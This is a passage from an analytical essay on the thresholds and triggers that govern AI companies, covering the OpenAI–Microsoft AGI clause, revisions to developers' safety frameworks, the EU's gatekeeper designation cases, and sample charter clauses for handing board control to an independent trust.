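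A lot of money still depended on the panel's decision. OpenAI was paying Microsoft about 20% of its revenue, or about $7 billion on the $35 billion forecast for 2026. The announcement didn't name the panel's members or explain how they would decide. The panel also had no stated power to start a review, so if OpenAI had built AGI and kept quiet, there would have been no review.

On 27 February 2026, the day OpenAI announced new funding, OpenAI and Microsoft stated jointly that their contract's definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it remained the same (OpenAI, 2026). On 27 April they published new terms. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft's licence would run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive.

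The April announcement never mentions AGI. Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) calls the new wording an "apparent reference" to the clause, and Willison concludes that the clause is dead, which is a sensible reading, at least for the payments and the licence. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports a commercial reason for the talks: OpenAI wanted to sell products through Amazon's cloud, and Microsoft thought this might break their contract.

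Removing the trigger ended the dispute over who should certify that it had been met. It also removed the clause's original protection, which was meant to keep a world-changing technology from belonging to a single profit-driven company. The public would have benefited from that protection but wasn't a party to the contract, so OpenAI and Microsoft didn't need the public's consent to remove it.

Insider Monkey's *OpenAI Declares “AGI Era” With Astra Launch* reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told a briefing on 3 September that he personally believed the company had reached AGI. Three days later, TMTPost's *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI* reported that an OpenAI executive considered the company 80% of the way to AGI. Under the October terms, a panel might have had to choose between those views with billions of dollars at stake.

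Reuters contrasts the clause with triggers used in other industries. Some catastrophe bonds now pay out based on the wind speed at a particular place, after vague terms led to a five-year legal fight over a 2008 hurricane. Buyers of biotechnology companies often promise an extra payment if the US Food and Drug Administration approves a drug by a certain date. The agency would have to make that decision anyway, and neither buyer nor seller controls it. No regulator yet makes a comparable finding about AGI.

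### Safety frameworks that changed near the line

OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement to change the AGI clause. A developer can usually change its own safety framework without asking anyone outside the company.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, required new tests at least every three months while a model was in training. In October 2024 the company extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one led to rushed, lower-quality testing. The same revision also required Anthropic to show that a model was below the threshold, which made that part of the policy stricter.

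In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that the standard no longer required protecting a model's weights from sophisticated insiders, including employees who already had access to the systems that processed the weights. Eight days later the company released Claude Opus 4, the first model to need that standard. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, criticised the change. The narrower promise may have been more honest, because few security systems can stop a skilled insider, but Anthropic made the change just before it would have had to keep the broader one.

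The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to unilaterally pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. The new version separated what the company would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic also promised to publish regular risk reports, with outside review in some cases.

Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, told *Time* magazine that stopping would not help anyone if competitors were racing ahead. The argument is serious, but it also applied in 2023, when Anthropic already had competitors and made the promise anyway. By February 2026, the company found it hard to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, so the promise was closer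 to restricting its work.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework changed in a similar way. The first version, from December 2023, tracked four categories of risk, including persuasion. In 2024, OpenAI rated its o1 model "medium" for persuasion, one level below the rating at which the framework restricted release. In April 2025, it removed the category, saying it could handle persuasion better through other rules, such as a ban on using its products for political campaigning.

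The 2025 version also let OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The framework still had an effect three months later, when OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as its first model with High capability in biology and applied the safeguards.

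### Congress moves the bank threshold

Laws are harder to change than company policies, but legislators also loosen them. In May 2018 Congress passed a bill that raised the Dodd-Frank Act's main threshold for stricter bank supervision from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. The Senate had approved it 67 to 31, with support from both parties.

There was a good case for some increase. Daniel Tarullo, the Federal Reserve governor who led its bank supervision, had suggested $100 billion in 2014. Barney Frank, one of the two legislators the act is named after, also thought $50 billion was too low, though he had joined the board of Signature, a bank that stood to benefit. The rules had applied to some fairly simple regional lenders whose failure would probably not threaten the whole system.

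The case for $250 billion was weaker. Consumer prices rose by about 15% between 2010 and 2018, so inflation alone would have justified a threshold of about $58 billion. Some of the support for a higher threshold came from banks that were about to cross the old one. In 2015, when Silicon Valley Bank had about $40 billion in assets, its chief executive asked the Senate to raise the threshold.

Silicon Valley Bank had $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022, more than four times the old threshold but below the new one. It failed in March 2023. A Federal Reserve review found that the looser rules adopted after the 2018 law and a less assertive approach to supervision had made the bank harder to supervise effectively. The law had let the Federal Reserve keep stricter standards for banks above $100 billion, so Congress was only partly responsible. The bank's managers had also mishandled basic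 interest-rate risk, and supervisors had been slow to make them fix it.

### Is a revision a correction or an escape?

The best defence of these changes is that drafters set the original thresholds with little information, and a rule that can never change would keep their bad guesses in force. Nobody in 2023 knew how long it would take to test a frontier model properly, just as nobody in 2010 knew which banks would cause the next crisis.

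But if drafters are guessing, they will probably set some thresholds too loosely and others too strictly. If both mistakes are equally likely, five honest corrections would all loosen the rules only about 3% of the time (1 in 32). A long run of changes that favor the people bound by a rule is therefore some evidence that they are escaping it, unless the drafters deliberately started with a strict rule.

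Anthropic's 2024 revision put the burden of proof on the company, and the 2026 version added outside review, so it is unfair to treat every revision as a retreat. The timing of the May 2025 change is harder to defend, because the company knew which model was about to need the standard and could have revised it months earlier.

It also matters whether the person revising the trigger stands to gain from the change. Tarullo had no bank to free from supervision when he supported a higher bank threshold. The same reasoning, even if correct, deserves closer scrutiny when a chief executive uses it to revise a framework that would stop the company's next release. The conflict of interest is greater for a contingent control transfer, because the founders would be revising a rule about their own power.

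### What makes a rule harder to undo

A drafter can protect a rule by requiring more people to agree to any change, especially people who gain nothing from weakening the rule.

A governance rule is harder to remove from the company's charter than from an internal policy, which managers or the board can usually rewrite. A charter amendment needs a shareholder vote as well as the board's approval, and under Delaware law a class of shares normally gets a separate vote on an amendment that would harm its special rights. A charter rule that gives outsiders their own class of shares can therefore let them veto the rule's removal.

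The wording has to cover mergers as well as amendments. In 1989, a Delaware court held that a group of preferred shareholders in Warner Communications had no separate vote on a merger that would remove their special rights, because their protection didn't clearly extend to mergers. In a 1998 case, preferred shareholders in Avatex did get a vote, because their charter covered changes made "by merger, consolidation or otherwise". Without similar wording, founders could undo a control transfer by merging the company into a new one with a different charter.

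**One option is to let an outsider sue.** OpenAI Group and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, which must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. In Delaware, only shareholders can sue to enforce that balance, and they generally need to own at least 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth in a listed company if that is less. People the company promises to benefit can't sue on that basis.

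A contract can give outsiders more power. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of US contract law, two parties who make a promise for a third party's benefit can agree that they may not later remove it. OpenAI and Microsoft could have named an independent charity as a beneficiary of the AGI clause and required its consent to any change. The charity would have needed a right to see the relevant documents and money for lawyers. It might also have accepted a settlement, though the companies would have had to offer one.

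The supermajority needed to protect a rule from repeal depends on who holds the votes. If founders and their allies hold 60%, they can repeal the rule alone by simple majority, but a 75% requirement means they also need 37.5% of the other votes (15 ÷ 40). If they hold 80%, they can meet the 75% requirement alone. Excluding the votes of the people the rule binds is safer, as Bebchuk and Kastiel propose for votes on whether founders keep their extra voting power.

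A supermajority requirement doesn't protect a rule if a simple majority can remove the requirement first. Delaware law deals with this by requiring the same supermajority to remove a supermajority clause from a charter. The amendment terms for Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust became stricter over time, so they protected the rule least at the start.

California's SB 53 requires a large developer that materially changes its safety framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Critics can then challenge a weak justification, but the change may already have taken effect. Companies should instead give notice 90 days before a change, so that employees, investors and regulators have time to object.

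A longer delay could stop companies from changing a rule just as they reach its threshold. The Twenty-seventh Amendment to the US Constitution similarly delays changes to legislators' pay until after the next election to the House of Representatives. An AI company's charter could require a 12-month wait before any amendment that weakens its trigger takes effect. If the trigger variable doubled every six months, it would grow fourfold during the wait, so an amendment made after the company had passed a quarter of the threshold would take effect too late.

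All these protections also preserve mistakes. If Anthropic had locked in its original testing schedule, it might still be running rushed tests every three months. Drafters can protect the certifier and the consequence more strongly than the threshold, and let someone not bound by the rule update it. In the EU, for example, the Commission can change the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, but the European Parliament and the member states' governments normally have three months to object.

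## Combining variables in one rule

Each trigger variable misses different companies. A trigger based on capital raised can miss a laboratory funded by its parent company, and one based on revenue can miss a laboratory with nothing to sell. Drafters can catch some of these companies by using two variables, but they have to decide whether a company must reach one threshold or both.

Suppose trigger A misses 20% of the companies it should catch and gives a false alarm at 5% of the others, while trigger B misses 30% and gives a false alarm at 10%. Assume for now that their errors are independent. An "either" rule activates when a company meets at least one trigger, so it misses a company only if both triggers do:

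0.20 × 0.30 = 6%

It gives a false alarm if either trigger does:

1 − (0.95 × 0.90) = 14.5%

A "both" rule activates only when a company meets both triggers. It misses 44% of true cases (1 − 0.80 × 0.70), but its false-alarm rate is only 0.5% (0.05 × 0.10). The table applies each rule to 1,000 companies, 100 of which have reached the point where the rule should activate.

| Rule | Correct activations | Mistaken activations | Share of activations that are mistakes |
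|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 80 | 45 | 36% |
| B alone | 70 | 90 | 56% |
| Either | 94 | About 131 | 58% |
| Both | 56 | About 5 | 7% |

A "both" rule is also easier to game than an "either" rule, because a company can escape it by staying below whichever threshold is easier to avoid. If one threshold is headcount, for example, the company can escape by hiring through an agency. Under an "either" rule, it has to stay below both thresholds.

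An "either" rule also activates earlier than a "both" rule. Anthropic had raised $6 billion by about March 2024 but could rule out that its models had reached the ASL-3 capability threshold until May 2025. With those two triggers, an "either" rule would have activated about 14 months before a "both" rule. California's SB 53 applies its full duties only to developers with both high compute and high revenue, allowing this kind of delay in order to spare small developers.

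### Why similar variables add little

The 6% figure depends on the two triggers missing different companies. Capital raised and valuation often change in the same funding round, so a company that avoids one line may well avoid the other. If a and b are the two miss rates and r is the correlation between the misses, the chance that both triggers miss the same company is:

ab + r × √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

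With a correlation of 0.5, this comes to 0.06 + 0.5 × 0.183, or about 15%. The same formula works for false alarms.

| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 | Complete overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Either": misses | 6% | 15% | 20% |
| "Either": false alarms | 14.5% | 11% | 10% |
| "Both": misses | 44% | 35% | 30% |
| "Both": false alarms | 0.5% | 4% | 5% |

In the last column, B misses every company that A misses and gives a false alarm wherever A does. The "either" rule therefore misses the same companies as A alone and gives the same false alarms as B alone, so it is worse than using A.

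Drafters should pair variables that fail for different reasons, such as capital raised and a capability evaluation. A laboratory funded by its parent company may not raise enough outside capital to activate the rule, but that funding doesn't affect its models' test results. There are too few frontier developers to measure how often such variables fail together, so any precise error rate for a combined rule would be a guess.

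### Using a cheap measure to start an expensive one

A two-stage rule uses an easily checked number to decide which companies to examine, and a more careful review to decide what happens to them. Heim and Koessler's proposal for compute thresholds and capability tests works this way.

Suppose the "either" rule, with independent errors, selects companies for a review that costs $2 million. The review misses 10% of the true cases that reach it and wrongly confirms 5% of the false alarms. Together, the rule and the review miss about 15% of true cases (1 − 0.94 × 0.90) and falsely flag 0.7% of the other companies (0.145 × 0.05). That is almost as few false alarms as the "both" rule, with about a third as many misses. About 225 of the 1,000 companies need a review, which saves roughly $1.55 billion compared with reviewing them all.

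The initial threshold should be low, because reviewers can dismiss a false alarm but can't help with a company that is never referred to them. The main drawback is that reviews take time. The last stage of MetLife's took 17 months. A rule can reduce the harm from such delays by imposing some duties during the review.

### Matching the form to the consequence

Among the 1,000 companies, the "either" rule produces 38 fewer misses but 126 more false alarms than the "both" rule. It is the better choice if a miss is more than about 3.3 times as bad as a false alarm (126 ÷ 38).

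When a false alarm imposes a reporting duty that costs a company $1 million before the regulator lifts it, an "either" rule is worthwhile if each miss would cost more than $3.3 million. If a false alarm instead replaces a good board and destroys $1 billion of value, each miss would have to cost more than $3.3 billion. Many more false alarms are therefore acceptable when the rule triggers a reporting duty than when it permanently transfers control.

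A late transfer of control is less dangerous if outside evaluators are already inside the company, because they can raise the alarm in the meantime. This weakens the case for moving control on an "either" rule too, though that case is still reasonable for someone who expects a dangerous model to cause far more than $3.3 billion of harm. If a critic's main worry is that the founders will ignore the alarm, a temporary veto over the model's release would address it better.

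### The EU's gatekeeper test

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) already combines several variables in one rule. It applies to "gatekeepers", large companies that control important routes between businesses and their customers, and restricts how they run services such as search engines, social networks and browsers. *Regulation (EU) 2022/1925 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (EUR-Lex, 2022) sets three requirements for counting as a gatekeeper and presumes that a company meets each one if it reaches certain figures.

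| Requirement | Figures that create the presumption |
|---|---|
| A significant impact on the EU market | EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one. The company must also offer the same service in at least three member states. |
| A service that is an important gateway for businesses to reach users | At least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in the last financial year |
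| An entrenched and durable position | Both user figures reached in each of the last three financial years |

The test is an "either" rule inside a "both" rule. Turnover or market value is enough for the financial part, but the company also needs the users, and needs to have kept them. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. The company notifies the European Commission within two months of meeting all the thresholds.
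2. It can argue in the notice that, exceptionally, it doesn't meet one of the underlying requirements.
3. The Commission has 45 working days from receiving complete information to designate the company. If the company's arguments "manifestly" call the presumptions into question, the Commission can open a market investigation instead.
4. A designated company has six months to comply.

If a company stays silent, the Commission can still designate it using whatever information is available. After an investigation, the Commission can also designate a company that is below the thresholds but meets the underlying requirements. It reviews each gatekeeper at least every three years. The duties continue during the review and end only if the Commission decides to lift them.

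The notice, decision and compliance periods add up to about ten months. In that time, a quantity that doubles every six months would more than triple. The three-year test prevents a passing fad from activating the DMA, but it would be far too slow for an AI company.

### A failed challenge and a successful rebuttal

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, notified the Commission on 3 July 2023 and became a gatekeeper about nine weeks later. TikTok had 125 million EU users in 2022, and ByteDance's market value was well above €75 billion. But its EU turnover had been below €7.5 billion in all three years, so a rule based on turnover alone would not have covered it.

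ByteDance argued that its low turnover showed it had little impact in Europe, and that its market value came mainly from China. The General Court of the European Union rejected both arguments in *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-1077/23* (2024). High turnover shows that a company already makes money from its European users, while a high market value suggests that it could soon do so. ByteDance could also use wealth from China to strengthen its position in Europe.

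The Commission was wrong to treat ByteDance's low turnover as irrelevant, but the court held that this didn't change the result. To rebut a presumption, a company has to show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumption is in doubt. ByteDance wanted mere doubts to be enough.

ByteDance appealed. On 15 October 2026, Advocate General Biondi, who advises the EU's highest court, proposed that the court dismiss the appeal, according to Schrepel (2026) in *The DMA’s first opinion, and the case law it walked past*. The opinion covers only some of ByteDance's grounds, and the court doesn't have to follow it. Biondi also concluded that the Commission must open an investigation when a company's arguments are strong enough, although the law's wording is only that it "may".

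The case is good evidence that a valuation threshold can cover a company before its revenue catches up, but only weak evidence that regulators can settle a disputed valuation, because ByteDance accepted that it was above the threshold. A private company with a headline valuation of €100 billion and the average overstatement that Gornall and Strebulaev found would really be worth about €68 billion, and could fairly argue that it was below the threshold.

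Unlike ByteDance, Microsoft avoided designation for a service that met the thresholds. The Commission investigated its Edge browser and decided in February 2024 not to designate it. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission closes market investigations on Microsoft’s and Apple’s services* lists three other services that met the thresholds but were not designated after an investigation: Microsoft's Bing search engine, Microsoft's advertising service, and Apple's iMessage.

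Opera, which makes a rival browser, sued to have Edge covered. Its main argument, according to Stanciuc's *Opera loses EU court fight to have Microsoft Edge labelled a gatekeeper* (2026), was that Windows users have to go through Edge to download another browser, so Edge controls access even if they never open it again. The General Court ruled against Opera in September 2026. According to imgpress' *Regolamento sui mercati digitali* (2026), the judges accepted that the Commission could rely on how little people used Edge compared with other browsers. They also accepted that it could consider Edge's use of the Blink engine, which limits Microsoft's independent control, and could find that preinstalling Edge on Windows didn't make it an important gateway.

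Someone who opens a browser once adds as much to a count of monthly users as someone who uses it all day. Microsoft corrected for this in its rebuttal, which a purely automatic rule would not have allowed. But the investigation took about five months, and the Commission did not designate Edge in the meantime. Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, the extra duties stay in force while the Commission considers a rebuttal.

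Court challenges can take much longer. Agence Europe's *DMA* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the General Court annulled Meta's designation for its Marketplace service, 33 months after the Commission made it. If a court took that long to annul a mistaken transfer of control, the new directors might already have replaced the chief executive or sold part of the company.

The EU's General Court has also made it harder for companies to stay below the user thresholds by counting each version of a service separately. Xinhua's *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act* (2026) reports that the court treated the versions of Apple's App Store for different devices as one service, so Apple has to count their users together.

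### Averages, exit lines, indexation and backstop dates

Averaging keeps a brief spike or dip from deciding whether a company meets the threshold. The DMA, for example, averages market value over a year. But an average lags behind growth. If a company's value doubles every six months, its 12-month average reaches the threshold only when its current value is about 1.8 times the threshold. With a three-month average, the figure is about 1.2 times. A shorter average is therefore better for a fast-growing company, even though it smooths out less of the short-term variation.

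A lower exit threshold stops duties from switching on and off when a company stays near the entry threshold. Suppose a rule applies above $500 million in revenue, and a company's 12-month total is $510 million, then $490 million, then $520 million in successive quarters. With a single threshold, its duties would start, stop and start again. If they ended only below $350 million, they would continue throughout.

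The drawback is that a company whose revenue settles at $400 million keeps duties meant for a larger one. Managers also have more reason to stay under the entry line, because crossing it is harder to undo. The DMA has no numerical exit line, so the Commission can judge whether a company has lost its position, but it is harder to predict when the duties will end.

Indexation updates a threshold automatically. If prices rise by 3% a year, a $500 million threshold becomes about $580 million after five years, so inflation alone doesn't bring smaller companies under the rule. A threshold indexed to the AI industry would rise much faster. If a 10²⁶ FLOP threshold doubled every six months along with the largest training runs, it would reach 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP after two years.

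Indexing the threshold would keep the rule focused on the leading developers, but the rule would no longer cover a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP that could help someone build a weapon. Indexation therefore suits a rule about a company's relative power better than one about a fixed danger. The index also needs to be chosen carefully, because if the threshold rises too fast, a company may never reach it, as might have happened with the profit test in OpenAI's deal with Microsoft.

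A backstop date limits how long founders can postpone a rule, but it can also transfer control of a company that has stayed small and harmless. Drafters can prevent this by adding a minimum size, although founders could then avoid the rule by keeping the company below that size.

### Sample clause for a control transfer

This is a sample clause for a company's charter, and its numbers are examples. "The Trust" is a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company.

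1. The company must notify the Certifier when its total capital raised reaches $5 billion or its computing costs over 12 months reach $2 billion. Capital includes convertible notes and the value of chip leases longer than a year.
2. The Certifier is a panel named in this charter. Its members choose their own successors, and neither the founders nor the Trust can remove them.
3. Within 90 days of the notice, and every six months after that, the Certifier must publish a finding on whether the company's models can more likely than not do most of its AI research without human direction. If the company withholds records that the Certifier needs, the Certifier must find that they can.
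4. Sixty days after a positive finding, the Trust permanently gains the right to elect a majority of the board. During those 60 days, the company cannot merge, issue voting shares or transfer its model weights without the Trust's consent.
5. If the Certifier has made no positive finding by 1 January 2033, the Trust gains the same right on that date, unless the company has raised less than $1 billion.
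6. The company cannot weaken this clause by amendment, merger or consolidation without the Trust's consent.

The financial conditions are joined by "or" because meeting one only starts a review. The transfer itself requires a finding of "more likely than not", a higher standard than "cannot rule out".

### Sample clause for oversight escalation

This clause is an illustration for a statute. It accepts more false alarms because the regulator can lift the duties.

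1. The duties begin 30 days after a company commits to a training run of more than 10²⁶ FLOP, or after a quarter ends in which customers' payments for its models over the past 12 months exceed $500 million. Affiliates count as part of the company.
2. The company must notify the regulator within 14 days of either event. Once the duties begin, it must publish a safety framework and give outside evaluators access to its models, tests and records.
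3. The company can argue that its models pose no serious risk. The duties continue while the regulator decides.
4. The duties end when the regulator confirms that payments have stayed below $350 million for eight quarters in a row, and that the company has no model above the compute line in use or in training.
5. The dollar amounts rise with consumer prices each January. The regulator can change the compute line after 90 days' notice.

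### Running both clauses on an invented company

Suppose both clauses are in force from 2027. A company's sales are running at $100 million a year on 1 January 2028 and double every six months. Inflation is 3%, which raises the revenue threshold to about $530 million by 2029. All the figures and events in the table are invented.

| Date | Event | Annual rate of sales |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2028 | The company commits to a training run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | $126 million |
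| 31 March 2028 | The oversight duties begin | $141 million |
| 1 July 2028 | The company releases the model | $200 million |
| 1 June 2029 | A funding round takes total capital raised from $4 billion to $9 billion, and the company notifies the Certifier | $713 million |
| 30 August 2029 | The Certifier finds that the models can't yet do most of the research | $1.0 billion |
| 30 September 2029 | Payments over the past 12 months pass the revenue line, at about $610 million | $1.1 billion |
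| 28 February 2030 | The Certifier makes a positive finding | $2.0 billion |
| 29 April 2030 | The Trust gains the right to elect a majority of the board | $2.5 billion |

The oversight duties begin three months before the model's release, because the company's commitment to the training run activates them. A test based on $500 million of revenue in the previous calendar year would not have applied until January 2030, 21 months later.

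The control transfer comes almost 11 months after the company passes the capital line, and its sales more than triple in that time. Much of that wait may be justified, since the models weren't capable enough at the first review. But if a new model reached the required level on 1 November 2029, the transfer would be six months late, and sales would have doubled during the delay. Reviews every three months would shorten the wait but leave less time for careful testing.

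The backstop date helps much less. If the Certifier kept wrongly finding that the models fell short, and sales continued to double every six months, the company would be selling about $100 billion a year by the time the Trust gained its majority in 2033. If the date were January 2030 instead, annual sales would be $1.6 billion when the Trust gained its majority, but founders whose models were still unremarkable could then lose control of their board.
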